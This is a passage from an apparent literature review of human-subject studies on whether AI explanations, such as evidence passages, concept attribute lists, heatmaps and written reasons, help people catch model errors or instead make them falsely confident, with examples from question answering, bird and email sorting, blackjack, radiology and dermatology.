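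People who wrongly gave a definite answer to an open statement also tended to be more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". The difference was clear for the ranking chart and the diagram or formula, but not for the other two formats. When the explanation did settle the statement, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't.

Xuan and colleagues interpret the confidence in wrong answers as overconfidence. However, "cannot infer" can mean either "I am sure the explanation doesn't settle this" or "I don't know". If many people meant the second, their lower confidence would be expected. But the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times), so doubt was probably not the main reason for choosing it. Some of the wrong answers may also have come from general knowledge. Many people know that a high BMI raises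 the risk of diabetes, and they may have applied that knowledge without noticing that the chart didn't show this.

### When the explanation is evidence

People did better in a study where the explanation gave them something to compare with the question. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), 525 people judged an assistant's answers to factual questions. The assistant searched Wikipedia, and its explanation was usually the sentence or passage where it found the answer. Again, half the answers were wrong.

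Participants could only accept or reject an answer. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 15 cents, and rejecting made no difference to the bonus. Participants might therefore have rejected an answer because they thought it was wrong or because they couldn't judge it.

All the groups in the table heard or read the assistant's confidence as a percentage. The figures for right answers follow from the overall accuracy that González and colleagues report.

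| Added to the confidence figure | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, spoken | 40% | 76% | 0.97 |
| One sentence, spoken | 34% | 85% | 1.46 |
| One sentence, on screen | 32% | 81% | 1.36 |
| Whole passage, on screen | 30% | 85% | 1.57 |

This fully counts as caution, since people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. The clearest comparison is between the two spoken versions, because no group saw only the confidence figure on screen. Part of the advantage in the last two rows may therefore come from reading instead of listening. When people heard the whole passage or a specially written summary, they accepted more right answers than with the confidence figure alone, but they were no better at rejecting wrong ones.

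Even in the best group, people accepted 30% of the wrong answers. González and colleagues had one person sort the errors by what had misled people. Between 60% and 65% involved explanations that were plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the assistant named Saint Anthony of Padua, with 37% confidence, and gave a sentence that described him as a Portuguese priest but didn't mention adoption. People who accepted this answer made the same mistake as those who read a direction into the ranking chart.

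Another 30% to 35% of errors came from words that appeared in both the question and the evidence. The assistant said that baseball's National League has 30 teams and quoted a sentence that began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League (NL)". The rest of the sentence gave the correct answer, that the 30 teams were split between two leagues with 15 in each, but many people stopped at the matching words. The remaining 3% to 5% of errors involved things people already believed.

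### Using the verdict or doing more research

If people stop being unsure too easily, it might help to explain the model's doubts instead of its answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people and an AI fact-checker. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents it had used. They then chose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research". The AI was wrong about four of the claims.

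One group read explanations of the verdict. Another read explanations of the uncertainty, which listed the phrases that had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. A third group saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | AI right: verdict used | AI wrong: verdict used | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

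People who read about the AI's uncertainty used its verdicts least often, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. The three groups were almost equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and any differences in how often they used the verdicts could be due to chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, also reports no significant difference in over-reliance ($p = 0.31$).

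The explanations of uncertainty may have been hard to follow. For a claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, the explanation of the verdict quoted a line saying that a windmill on a good site could repay it within three years. One point in the explanation of the uncertainty was that the words "expended to" in a document matched "invested in building" in the claim. One participant called some of these explanations "contradictory and confused".

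People checked less when they saw an explanation. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those who read about the uncertainty and 57% of those who read about the verdict. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation often gave people enough information to decide. Those who saw explanations didn't accept noticeably more errors, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and nearly everyone still opened at least some of them. But with only four wrong verdicts per person, the study could have missed a modest increase.

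As in the study by González and colleagues, these results don't separate holding back from disagreeing with the AI. Participants who chose "do more research" could say that the AI was wrong or that they needed more information, but the comparison between groups combines the two answers. Choosing it also had no downside for them, because they received a flat fee and never had to do the research.

Confidence ratings don't separate caution from false confidence either, because a person can be quite sure that a claim needs more research. Sun found that people used the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they said they had relied on the documents, and 64% when they hadn't. Yet they were slightly more confident in their decisions when they had relied on the documents (5.82 out of 7, compared with 5.62). People may have turned to the documents because they were already suspicious, so the figures don't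 prove that reading the documents made anyone more cautious.

### Understanding or false confidence

When people stop saying "unsure" after seeing an explanation, they may have learned something, or they may only have become more willing to answer. The three-stage study by He and colleagues provides the best evidence for distinguishing the two, because it recorded judgements of the same answers before and after the explanation. Of the net increase in definite judgements, 61% were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

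That doesn't yet show that the explanations taught people anything, because we don't know how well the unsure people would have done at the first stage if they had been made to guess. If unsure people would be right half the time at either stage, accuracy over all the answers rises from 53% to 58% when the explanation appears. But people who gave a definite answer at the first stage were right 59% of the time. If the unsure people would have guessed just as well, the explanation raised overall accuracy by only about one point, and its main effect was to stop people from admitting doubt. A checkbox like the one Treviso and Martins used would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

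The pooled accuracy also doesn't show how people judged the wrong answers. In the main experiment, people who saw only an explanation made 135 definite judgements about wrong answers, and they accepted the answer in 91 of them, or two-thirds. If people in the three-stage study behaved the same way, most of those who stopped being unsure about a wrong answer ended up believing it, which would be false confidence. Pooled accuracy could still hold steady, because people who make a definite judgement about a right answer usually accept it too.

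## Attribute lists shown to people sorting birds and emails

The participants in He and colleagues' study judged answers about pictures they couldn't see. When people see a picture along with a list of attributes, they can check each attribute against the picture.

### From attributes to a label

A concept bottleneck model first gives each attribute a value. It then computes the label using only those values, and this restriction is the "bottleneck".

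In the sparrow model that Bogani and colleagues built, the first stage has six detectors, one per attribute. Each produces a value $v_i$ between −1 (clearly absent) and 1 (clearly present). The second stage multiplies the values by fixed weights and adds them up:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i v_i.$$

The label is "Savannah" if $s$ is zero or more, and "Le Conte's" otherwise. An absent attribute therefore counts as evidence for the other species.

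Take an invented bird, and suppose for simplicity that every weight is either 1 or −1.

| Attribute | Points to | Value | Box | Added to $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | Le Conte's | 0.2 | Blue | −0.2 |
| Warm-coloured chest | Le Conte's | 0.3 | Blue | −0.3 |
| Plain sides | Le Conte's | −0.5 | Grey | 0.5 |
| Crested head | Savannah | −0.1 | Grey | −0.1 |
| White throat | Savannah | 0.9 | Blue | 0.9 |
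| Striped chest | Savannah | −0.4 | Grey | −0.4 |

The total is 0.4, so the label is "Savannah". Two of the three blue boxes point to Le Conte's, but the white throat outweighs them because its value is so high. Participants saw only the colours of the boxes, and the researchers warned them that the same colours could go with different labels. So an attribute list doesn't always reveal the label, though it leaves little doubt when all six boxes point to one species.

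In some versions of the display, the user can also change an attribute by clicking its box, which moves its value to the opposite extreme. If the user decides that this bird's throat isn't white and clicks that box, the value drops from 0.9 to −1, the total becomes −1.5, and the label changes to "Le Conte's". A second click restores the original value. Because a correction always sets the value to an extreme, one click can outweigh several attributes that the model detected only weakly.

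The detectors were not very reliable. They got about 2.3 of the six attributes wrong per test photograph, judged by the typical attributes of each species. They found a striped chest on 29 of the 30 Savannah sparrows, but also on about 25 of the 29 Le Conte's sparrows. The model still labelled 81% of the photographs correctly, because the label depends on all six values and on how strong they are. A person checking the boxes could easily find a mistake beside a correct label.

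### Emails

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 363 people sorting emails and one with 342 sorting sparrows. They assigned each person to one of four levels of support:

- no support
- the model's label alone
- the label and six attribute boxes
- the label and six boxes that the person could click to change

Everyone sorted ten items and rated their confidence in each answer. The model had labelled eight of the items correctly and two incorrectly. Participants got no feedback. The five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus.

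The emails were either legitimate or fraudulent. Three attributes pointed to fraud (a problem alert, time pressure and a request to open an attachment) and three pointed to a legitimate email (an update notification, an operational tone and a request for a reply). In one email, which the model labelled legitimate, the writer asked for help finding a book about a boy who had disappeared in 1972. The researchers removed the senders' addresses so that people couldn't use them to spot fraud without the attributes.

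Overall accuracy was 76% with no support, 81% with the label alone and 83% with either kind of attribute display. The three groups that had the model's help did not differ significantly.

When the email labels were wrong, however, people were right 55% of the time with the label alone and 68% of the time with the fixed attribute boxes ($p = .047$). That $p$-value is already corrected for 12 comparisons, so it is stronger evidence than an uncorrected value of .047 would be. Only two emails in ten had wrong labels, so this 13-point gain adds less than three points to overall accuracy.

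The overall figures imply that both groups were right on about 87% of the correctly labelled emails. Therefore $d'$, which measures how well people told right labels from wrong ones, was about 1.3 with the label alone and 1.6 with the attributes. People shown the attributes accepted fewer wrong labels and about as many right ones, so they were more cautious without distrusting the labels in general.

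However, people shown attributes were no better at sorting these emails than people with no support. In the researchers' statistical model, the two groups were within a few points of each other. The label alone may have led people to make some of the model's errors, and the attributes may have counteracted this, but the drop from no support to the label alone was not statistically significant.

The attribute groups saw the boxes and also read instructions describing all six attributes and which class each one indicated. The other two groups read nothing about the attributes. Some of the 13 points could therefore have come from this short lesson in the signs of fraud. A label-only group given the same lesson would have shown whether they did.

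Letting people change the attributes brought no further gain. People clicked 6.9 times on average over the ten emails. They changed 22% of the boxes that disagreed with the dataset's annotations and 9% of those that agreed, so they were mostly using the feature as intended. But they were right about as often on the emails where they changed something (82%) as on the rest (83%).

A likely reason is that correcting all the attributes would have fixed hardly any more of the model's labels than it broke. The model labelled 93% of the test emails correctly when the researchers fed the annotated attributes into its second stage, compared with 92% when it used its own detections.

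Confidence did not differ between the four groups, and overall trust did not differ between the three groups that had the model's help. People who clicked at least once agreed slightly less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice (medians of 3.5 and 4 out of 7).

### Sparrows

Bogani and colleagues expected attributes to help more with the sparrows, which were unfamiliar but had easily visible markings, and the attributes did help overall accuracy more for the sparrows. The first three figures for wrong labels in this table are calculated from the other reported percentages, so they could be off by about four points.

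| Support | All birds | Model's label right | Model's label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label alone | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and attributes | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and changeable attributes | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Both attribute groups were significantly more accurate overall than people with no support, but the label-only group was not. All of that gain came from birds that the model had labelled correctly. On the wrongly labelled birds, people with fixed attributes were right about half the time. No difference between groups on these birds was statistically significant, but the closest ($p = .058$) was that people with fixed attributes did worse than people with no support.

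Compared with the label alone, the fixed attributes seem to have made people slightly more willing to accept any label, right or wrong. Their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, measured by $d'$, was about 1.2 with the label alone and 1.3 with the fixed attributes, a gap that rounding could explain. It was about 1.5 with changeable attributes, which may be a real improvement. Someone who accepted every label would have scored 80%, so even the best group barely beat the model.

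Fixed attributes did more harm for one species than for the other. In the statistical model, a typical person's accuracy on the two mislabelled photographs of the first species is about 84% with no support and 57% with fixed attributes. For the two mislabelled photographs of the second species, accuracy is 61% with no support and 53% with fixed attributes. With so few photographs, one unusually persuasive set of boxes could account for much of the difference between species.

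The people who remained in the no-support group may also have looked at the birds more carefully than the average participant in the other groups. The researchers excluded 196 people from this experiment for failing attention checks, and 130 of them were in the no-support group.

Participants used the clickable boxes more selectively than in the email experiment. They changed 33% of the misdetected attributes and only 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the birds where they changed at least one box, compared with 79% where they changed none. In this experiment, correcting the attributes could fix the label because all the sparrow model's errors came from misdetections.

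About a third of the people who could click never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy from 83% to 86% overall, significantly better than with the label alone, and from 60% to 65% when the label was wrong. But this comparison removes the least engaged people from only one of the groups. Bogani and colleagues answer that the same exclusion made no comparable difference with emails, so engagement can't be the whole explanation. This is somewhat persuasive, though looking carefully probably helps more with an unfamiliar bird than with an email. When the label was wrong, even the people who clicked did no better than people with no support.

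Median confidence, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 4 with changeable attributes and 3 with no support. No other pair of groups differed significantly. The extra confidence was reasonable on average, since accuracy was ten points higher, but the researchers did not report confidence separately for wrong labels. Overall trust again did not differ. People who clicked agreed less than the label-only group that the system could beat a novice (median 4 versus 5).

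### Right label, wrong attribute

Attributes can also lead people to reject a correct label. If the model correctly labels a bird "Savannah" but the box for a crested head is grey when the reader can see a crest, the reader may reasonably wonder what else the model got wrong.

Bogani and colleagues looked for this in the sparrow data. Two of them checked every photograph by eye and counted the misdetected attributes. With fixed boxes, each additional misdetected attribute multiplied the odds that people would accept a right label by 0.72. If people accept 90% of right labels when every box is correct, they would accept about 87% with one mistake and 82% with two. With changeable boxes, mistakes had almost no effect.

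This was an exploratory analysis, and only the difference between the two displays was significant ($p = .042$), so the drop with fixed boxes could be chance. The result makes sense, though, because a person who can click the box for the crest will see that the label stays the same and can stop worrying about it. Correctly labelled birds in the experiment had at most two misdetected attributes, so a less reliable detector might cause more rejections.

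### Why attributes caught errors in emails but not in sparrows

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models improve overall accuracy when people are unsure of the answer, when the attributes are easy to identify and when people interact with the model. But fixed attributes helped people catch errors with the familiar emails, whose attributes were vague, and not with the unfamiliar sparrows, whose attributes were clear. The two effects differ by about two standard errors, so this contrast may be partly due to chance.

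If the difference between the bird and email results is real, prior knowledge could explain it. Most people have read thousands of emails and form their own opinion of a new one. If the boxes point to "time pressure" and they can't find any in the email, they have a reason to keep that opinion. With the sparrows, most people had only a few example photographs and a list of each species' attributes. Boxes that matched the list may have seemed enough to identify the bird. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that people can't use an explanation to spot a model's errors without some knowledge of the task.

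People may also miss what an explanation implies about a model. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants seemed not to care whether a concept-based explanation suggested that an AI had used the background of a scene.

### Doctors and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models with doctors and with people playing blackjack. Participants changed attributes with sliders that ran from absent to present.

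The 12 doctors, all with expertise in dermatology, each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical attributes, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about seven of the ten photographs. Every doctor saw the attributes and could move the sliders, and half of them also saw heatmaps.

When doctors left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time (72 of 88 diagnoses), about 12 percentage points above its accuracy. When they moved a slider, they agreed with its original label 65.6% of the time (21 of 32). Furby and colleagues infer that doctors over-trusted the model when they didn't use the sliders, and that using them brought trust closer to the model's accuracy.

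The second inference is doubtful. Doctors probably used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model, which would lower agreement on those photographs even if the sliders had no effect. Agreeing 70% of the time with a model that is right 70% of the time isn't evidence of good judgement either. A doctor could reach that figure by accepting every right label and no wrong ones, or by accepting every wrong label and just over half of the right ones.

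The first inference is better supported. Across all the diagnoses, doctors agreed with the model's original label 77.5% of the time and were correct 78.3% of the time. With two possible diagnoses, these figures imply that they accepted about 90% of the right labels and about half of the wrong ones. The rates were almost the same for people who saw fixed attributes in the sparrow experiment. Since no doctor worked without attributes, the study can't show whether the attributes caused these rates.

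Only 14 of the doctors' 93 slider adjustments changed the model's label. The adjustments generally improved the accuracy of the attribute values but not of the label, so the doctors and the model apparently weighted the attributes differently.

In the other experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack. A model recommended a move in all but the first game. Its attributes described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Half the players had a model that was right 98.9% of the time in tests, and the rest had one that was right 81.3% of the time. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide.

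| Support | Better model: agreement | Better model: correct moves | Worse model: agreement | Worse model: correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 79.8% | 84.6% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Recommendation and attributes | 84.5% | 91.0% | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Without a model, players made the correct move 74.4% of the time. Showing players attributes raised both their agreement with the model and their accuracy, though the evidence is modest (one-sided $p$-values of .036 and .042). The players with the better model still agreed with it far less often than they should have, which is the opposite of what the doctors did. Many players probably had their own way of playing.

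Furby and colleagues also report that agreement was higher when players moved the sliders (86.7%) than when they didn't (77.1%). But they counted a decision as agreement if it matched the model's label either before or after the player moved the sliders, which gave slider users more chances to match. Slider users agreed with the original recommendation 76.7% of the time, almost the same as players who didn't use the sliders. Players may have adjusted the attributes until the model recommended what they wanted to do.

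Sliders did not clearly improve accuracy. The researchers did not report how often players followed wrong recommendations, so it is unclear how much of the gains from attributes came from caution and how much from deference. Following the better model more often was usually the right choice.

### Wild bees, twice

*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) adds attributes to an already trained classifier. An expert first names attributes that distinguish the classes, such as "fuzzy orange" for some species of wild bee. An image generator then draws bees with each attribute. For a new photograph, the method searches a mixture of these drawings and random pictures for the ten images most similar to it according to the classifier. It lists an attribute as present if at least four of the ten are drawings of that attribute.

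The classifier never uses these attributes to choose its label, so the label may still be right even if a reader finds a wrong attribute in the explanation.

In a test with five bee species, 41 people saw only the model's label and another 34 saw the label and the attributes. Each person sorted ten photographs, two of them mislabelled. The researchers chose mislabelled photographs for which the attributes matched the wrong species. People accepted 29.3% of the wrong labels without attributes and 23.5% with them.

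This result doesn't demonstrate that the explanations help people identify wrong predictions, although Chiaburu and colleagues say it does. The percentages correspond to about 24 acceptances out of 82 and 16 out of 68, and a difference of that size would often arise by chance ($p$ is about 0.4). The data are compatible with anything from a 20-point benefit to an 8-point harm.

The same researchers then ran a much larger experiment with 1,200 people in six groups, reported in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024). Participants sorted photographs of three bee species that are especially hard to tell apart. They sorted ten alone, then ten with the model's help, then ten more alone. Two groups saw attributes as picture patches marked green for relevant or red for not relevant. One group's patches came from CoProNN and the other's from TCAV, a method that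 measures how sensitive a classifier's output is to an attribute. Two other groups saw the three most similar photographs from the model's training data, chosen by two different methods.

| Shown with the model's label | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3% |
| Model's confidence | 52.3% |
| Confidence and CoProNN attributes | 47.7% |
| Confidence and TCAV attributes | 45.3% |
| Confidence and similar photographs, first method | 63.0% |
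| Confidence and similar photographs, second method | 69.1% |

Everyone who saw an explanation also saw the model's confidence, so the second row is a fairer comparison than the label alone. Compared with that row, CoProNN's attributes lowered the acceptance of wrong labels by five to seven points, while similar photographs raised it by 11 to 17. Compared with the label alone, the attributes made no difference. Their benefit over the second row is about the same size as in the small test, but it is hard to judge whether it is real without the number of answers behind each percentage.

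In Chiaburu and colleagues' data, similar photographs led people to repeat a model's wrong predictions but attributes did not, although the paper warns of this effect for explanations in general. Buçinca and colleagues found the reverse with plates of food, where people resisted errors better with similar examples than with ingredient lists. The difference may lie in the material. A plate of apples doesn't look like a plate of avocados, but the bees in Chiaburu and colleagues' study were chosen for looking alike, so three photographs of the wrong species would still resemble the one on the screen.

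Overall accuracy was similar in all six groups. People did no better on the last ten photographs than on the first ten, so they apparently had not learned to recognise the bees from the explanations.

The researchers report that people became less uncertain with the model's help. They measured uncertainty by how much participants' answers to the same photograph varied, which fell from 0.036 to 0.015. By this measure, people who all copy the same label score as certain even if each of them has doubts.

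### The missing three-way count

None of these experiments offered a "cannot tell" answer. No published study appears to count correct, wrong and "cannot tell" answers separately for explanations with few attributes and those with many. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether a longer list makes people cautious or falsely confident.

The confidence ratings in the sparrow experiment come closest to showing whether attributes made people falsely confident. People gave the lowest rating, which meant they were guessing, for an average of 1.01 of their ten birds with no support, 0.65 with the label alone, 0.37 with fixed attributes and 0.55 with changeable ones. People who saw attributes reported guessing less often, even though they were no better at catching wrong labels.

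Bogani and colleagues report a $p$-value below .001 for the difference between no support and fixed attributes. But a few participants did a lot of the guessing, so people varied much more than the test assumes. A simple comparison of the two averages gives a $p$-value of about .02, before correcting for six comparisons. The gap between the label alone and fixed attributes could easily be due to chance. With the emails, people seldom guessed, and the four groups didn't differ.

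These ratings also combine right and wrong labels, so they don't show whether the attributes removed doubt mainly about right labels, which would be useful, or about wrong ones too. Removing doubt about wrong labels would produce false confidence, which *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* suggests also happened among radiologists.

Another line of work tries to choose attributes that reveal the label as clearly as possible. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, train one program to write short attribute lists and another to guess the classifier's label from a list without seeing the picture. They rank the candidate lists by

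$$\text{fidelity} + \alpha \times P(\text{model's label} \mid \text{list}),$$

where fidelity is based on the share of the list that is true of the picture, $P$ is the probability that the guesser gives to the model's label, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters. The researchers found that lists chosen in this way also helped human readers infer the label.

The formula contains the model's label but not the true one. Suppose a model labels a Le Conte's sparrow "Savannah", and the bird has a warm-coloured chest and a white throat but no stripes. These invented numbers show how three possible lists would score.

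| List | Fidelity | Probability of "Savannah" | Score, $\alpha = 1$ | Score, $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured chest | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| White throat | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| White throat, striped chest | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 5.25 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the winning list is entirely true but leaves out the one attribute that would have warned the reader. With $\alpha = 5$, the winning list includes stripes the bird doesn't have. A reader who can see the photograph might notice that the stripes are false, but checking it for a "white throat" would only confirm that attribute.

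## Attribute scores and written reasons shown to doctors

Most of the people who sorted sparrows had only just learned which markings go with which species. Doctors already know which signs indicate which disease, and they can check an explanation against years of training. If knowing what the attributes mean protects people from a model's errors, doctors should be among the best protected.

### Longer explanations and readier acceptance

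Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, ran an early test with a program that suggested diagnoses for balance disorders. They report the decisions of seven clinicians, none a specialist in the field. For each invented patient, the clinician typed in the medical history, symptoms and examination results, saw a suggested diagnosis, and accepted or rejected it. About half of the suggested diagnoses were wrong. Four clinicians saw a comprehensive explanation that listed facts from all three sources, and the other three saw a selective one that listed only examination results.

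| Explanation | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Right diagnoses accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 11 of 15 | 12 of 13 | 16 of 28 |
| Selective | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 14 of 24 |

Clinicians who saw the longer list accepted more diagnoses, both correct and wrong, and made correct decisions at about the same rate as the others. But there were only seven clinicians. Three of them accepted every diagnosis they saw, and two of those three had seen the longer list. Without those three, the two groups accepted four and three wrong diagnoses out of eight.

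The clinicians' comments are more informative. One remarked "I guess this thing knows more than me" and accepted a wrong diagnosis. Another took the list as proof that the system was matching the patient with medical knowledge, although the researchers had made up the diagnoses and explanations in advance and the list repeated facts that the clinician had just entered. The selective list put people off because they assumed, on equally poor grounds, that the system had ignored the patient's history.

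*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* tested a real model with attributes that radiologists use. Six radiologists, four of them with more than nine years of experience, judged 36 lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The model, called Proto-Caps, scores attributes such as how round a nodule is, how sharp its margin is and whether it has spikes. For each attribute, it also finds a typical example among its training images, and it uses these examples to estimate how likely the nodule is to be malignant.

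The radiologists saw one of three levels of explanation with each nodule:

- a malignancy score from 1 (benign) to 5 (malignant)
- the malignancy score and the attribute scores
- the malignancy score, the attribute scores and an example image for each attribute

Each level had its own 12 nodules. In tests, the model was right on 93% of nodules, but Gallée and colleagues chose the 36 so that it was wrong on half of them. The radiologists saw the malignancy score at every level, so the explanations couldn't make the model's label easier to infer and could only affect whether the radiologists believed it.

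When the model was right, the radiologists' accuracy rose with each level of explanation. When it was wrong, they were about as accurate with attribute scores as with no explanation, but their accuracy fell when they also saw example images. They tended to be more confident in the wrong outputs when they saw more explanation, while their confidence in the right ones stayed much the same.

With the most detailed explanations, the radiologists seem to have become more willing to follow the model whether or not it was right. The attribute scores alone look better, because accuracy improved when the model was right and did not fall when it was wrong. But with these scores the radiologists also tended to trust the wrong outputs more, though this didn't yet change their diagnoses.

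These findings are tentative because Gallée and colleagues present the results as plots without significance tests, and each level includes only six wrong outputs, or 36 judgements. Two or three unusually misleading nodules at the richest level could have produced the drop in accuracy. The scoring also hides doubt, because a rating counted as correct if it was within one point of the reference. A radiologist who had no idea could choose 3 and be right about any nodule with a reference score between 2 and 4.

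The study also gave radiologists only a single flat slice with fixed contrast, whereas they normally examine a nodule in three dimensions, adjust the contrast and know the patient's history. Gallée and colleagues suggest that these limits made them less sure of themselves and easier to influence. Some attributes were also hard to check, since a long, thin nodule can look round if the slice cuts across it. Radiologists at their own workstations might well resist more of the errors.

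Five of the six participants said the attribute scores helped them judge malignancy, compared with three for the example images. Several described the explanations as a second opinion or a reminder of the criteria.

A larger study of named attributes also found that confidence rose. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), 116 dermatologists diagnosed the same skin lesions three times, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the characteristics the AI had detected, which were named in words and marked on the image. The original report, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that the explanations significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the AI. Everyone saw the explanations last, on lesions they had already judged twice, so familiarity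 may account for some of the extra confidence. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), also reported better accuracy.

### True reasons for a wrong diagnosis

An explanation can be accurate even if the diagnosis it supports is wrong. Hazy patches at the base of both lungs, for example, can be a sign of pneumonia or of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. An explanation might describe the patches correctly and still name the wrong cause.

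Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, therefore analysed the correctness of the explanation separately from that of the diagnosis. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. An AI suggested a finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

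Three radiologists decided which suggestions were right and rated how factually correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues called the upper half of the explanations correct and the lower half incorrect, which gives four combinations:

| | Incorrect explanation | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's suggestion wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI's suggestion right | Confusing | Convincing |

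They expected explanations to help in the revealing and convincing cases and harm in the other two. The next table shows their reported differences in participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Cases | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong suggestions | Text rather than heatmap | −6.2 |
| All wrong suggestions | Text rather than both | −7.3 |
| Misleading | Text rather than no explanation | −10.1 |
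| Confusing | Text rather than heatmap | +6.6 |
| Confusing | Text rather than both | +5.7 |
| Revealing and convincing | Both rather than no explanation | +6.3 |
| Revealing and convincing | Both rather than text | +7.1 |
| Revealing and convincing | Both rather than heatmap | +4.5 |
| Misleading and confusing | Heatmap rather than no explanation | −4.9 |
| Misleading and confusing | Both rather than no explanation | −3.9 |

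All of these except the last ($p = .06$) were significant before Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Some lost significance after the correction, but the benefit of combining text and heatmap in the revealing and convincing cases remained significant. The size of that benefit is a little uncertain, because the paper gives the gain over no explanation as 6.3 points in one place and 4.3 in another.

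The written explanations mostly made people agree more with the AI. Participants accepted 67.3% of its suggestions with text, compared with an average of 63.8% with the other displays. Overall accuracy was about the same with all four displays, so the extra acceptances must have been split roughly equally between right and wrong suggestions. Wrong suggestions were less than half as common as right ones, so acceptance rose by about six points for wrong suggestions and only two or three for right ones.

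Participants don't seem to have skipped the text. They spent an average of 42.8 seconds on an X-ray with a written explanation and 36.0 seconds on one without any. They also liked the text best and thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made every version equally accurate.

A bad heatmap could serve as a warning. When participants rejected a wrong suggestion, they rated its heatmap as more useful the less correct it was. A heatmap in the wrong part of the lung is easy to spot, but a sentence about the wrong disease still sounds like a radiologist's report, because the model learned to write its explanations from real reports. When participants saw both text and heatmap, they could check where the evidence for the sentence was supposed to be, which may be why the combination didn't share the weakness of text alone.

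The study gives little evidence about whether participants knew they were unsure. Anyone who doubted a suggestion could choose "maybe present", but Kayser and colleagues scored that as a positive answer, so a hesitant doctor's error counted the same as a certain one's. Text led people to accept more errors but did not make them noticeably more certain, since the share of positive answers that were "definitely present" did not differ significantly between the displays.

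### How much expertise protects

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that doctors can resist persuasive explanations. In the study, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions, with and without an AI that was right about 79% of the time. They typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a short list.

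One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a heatmap, similar images or written reasons. The reasons came from GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, but a separate classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers told GPT-4V what the classifier had decided, right or wrong, and asked it to explain why. Physicians who saw these reasons were therefore reading a case for the label, with no information about how the classifier had reached it.

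Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw written reasons. The difference was not significant ($p = .268$), and the data are compatible with the added reasons lowering accuracy by up to 21 points or raising it by up to 4. The study therefore shows no clear benefit from the reasons, but it is too small to establish that they did harm.

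When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays. In a separate experiment, 623 members of the public tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 points with written reasons. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise made them resilient.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. A physician who switched from their own wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis was misled, but their score stayed at zero. The public started at about 70% accuracy and had only two options, so anyone who gave up a correct answer to follow the AI lost accuracy.

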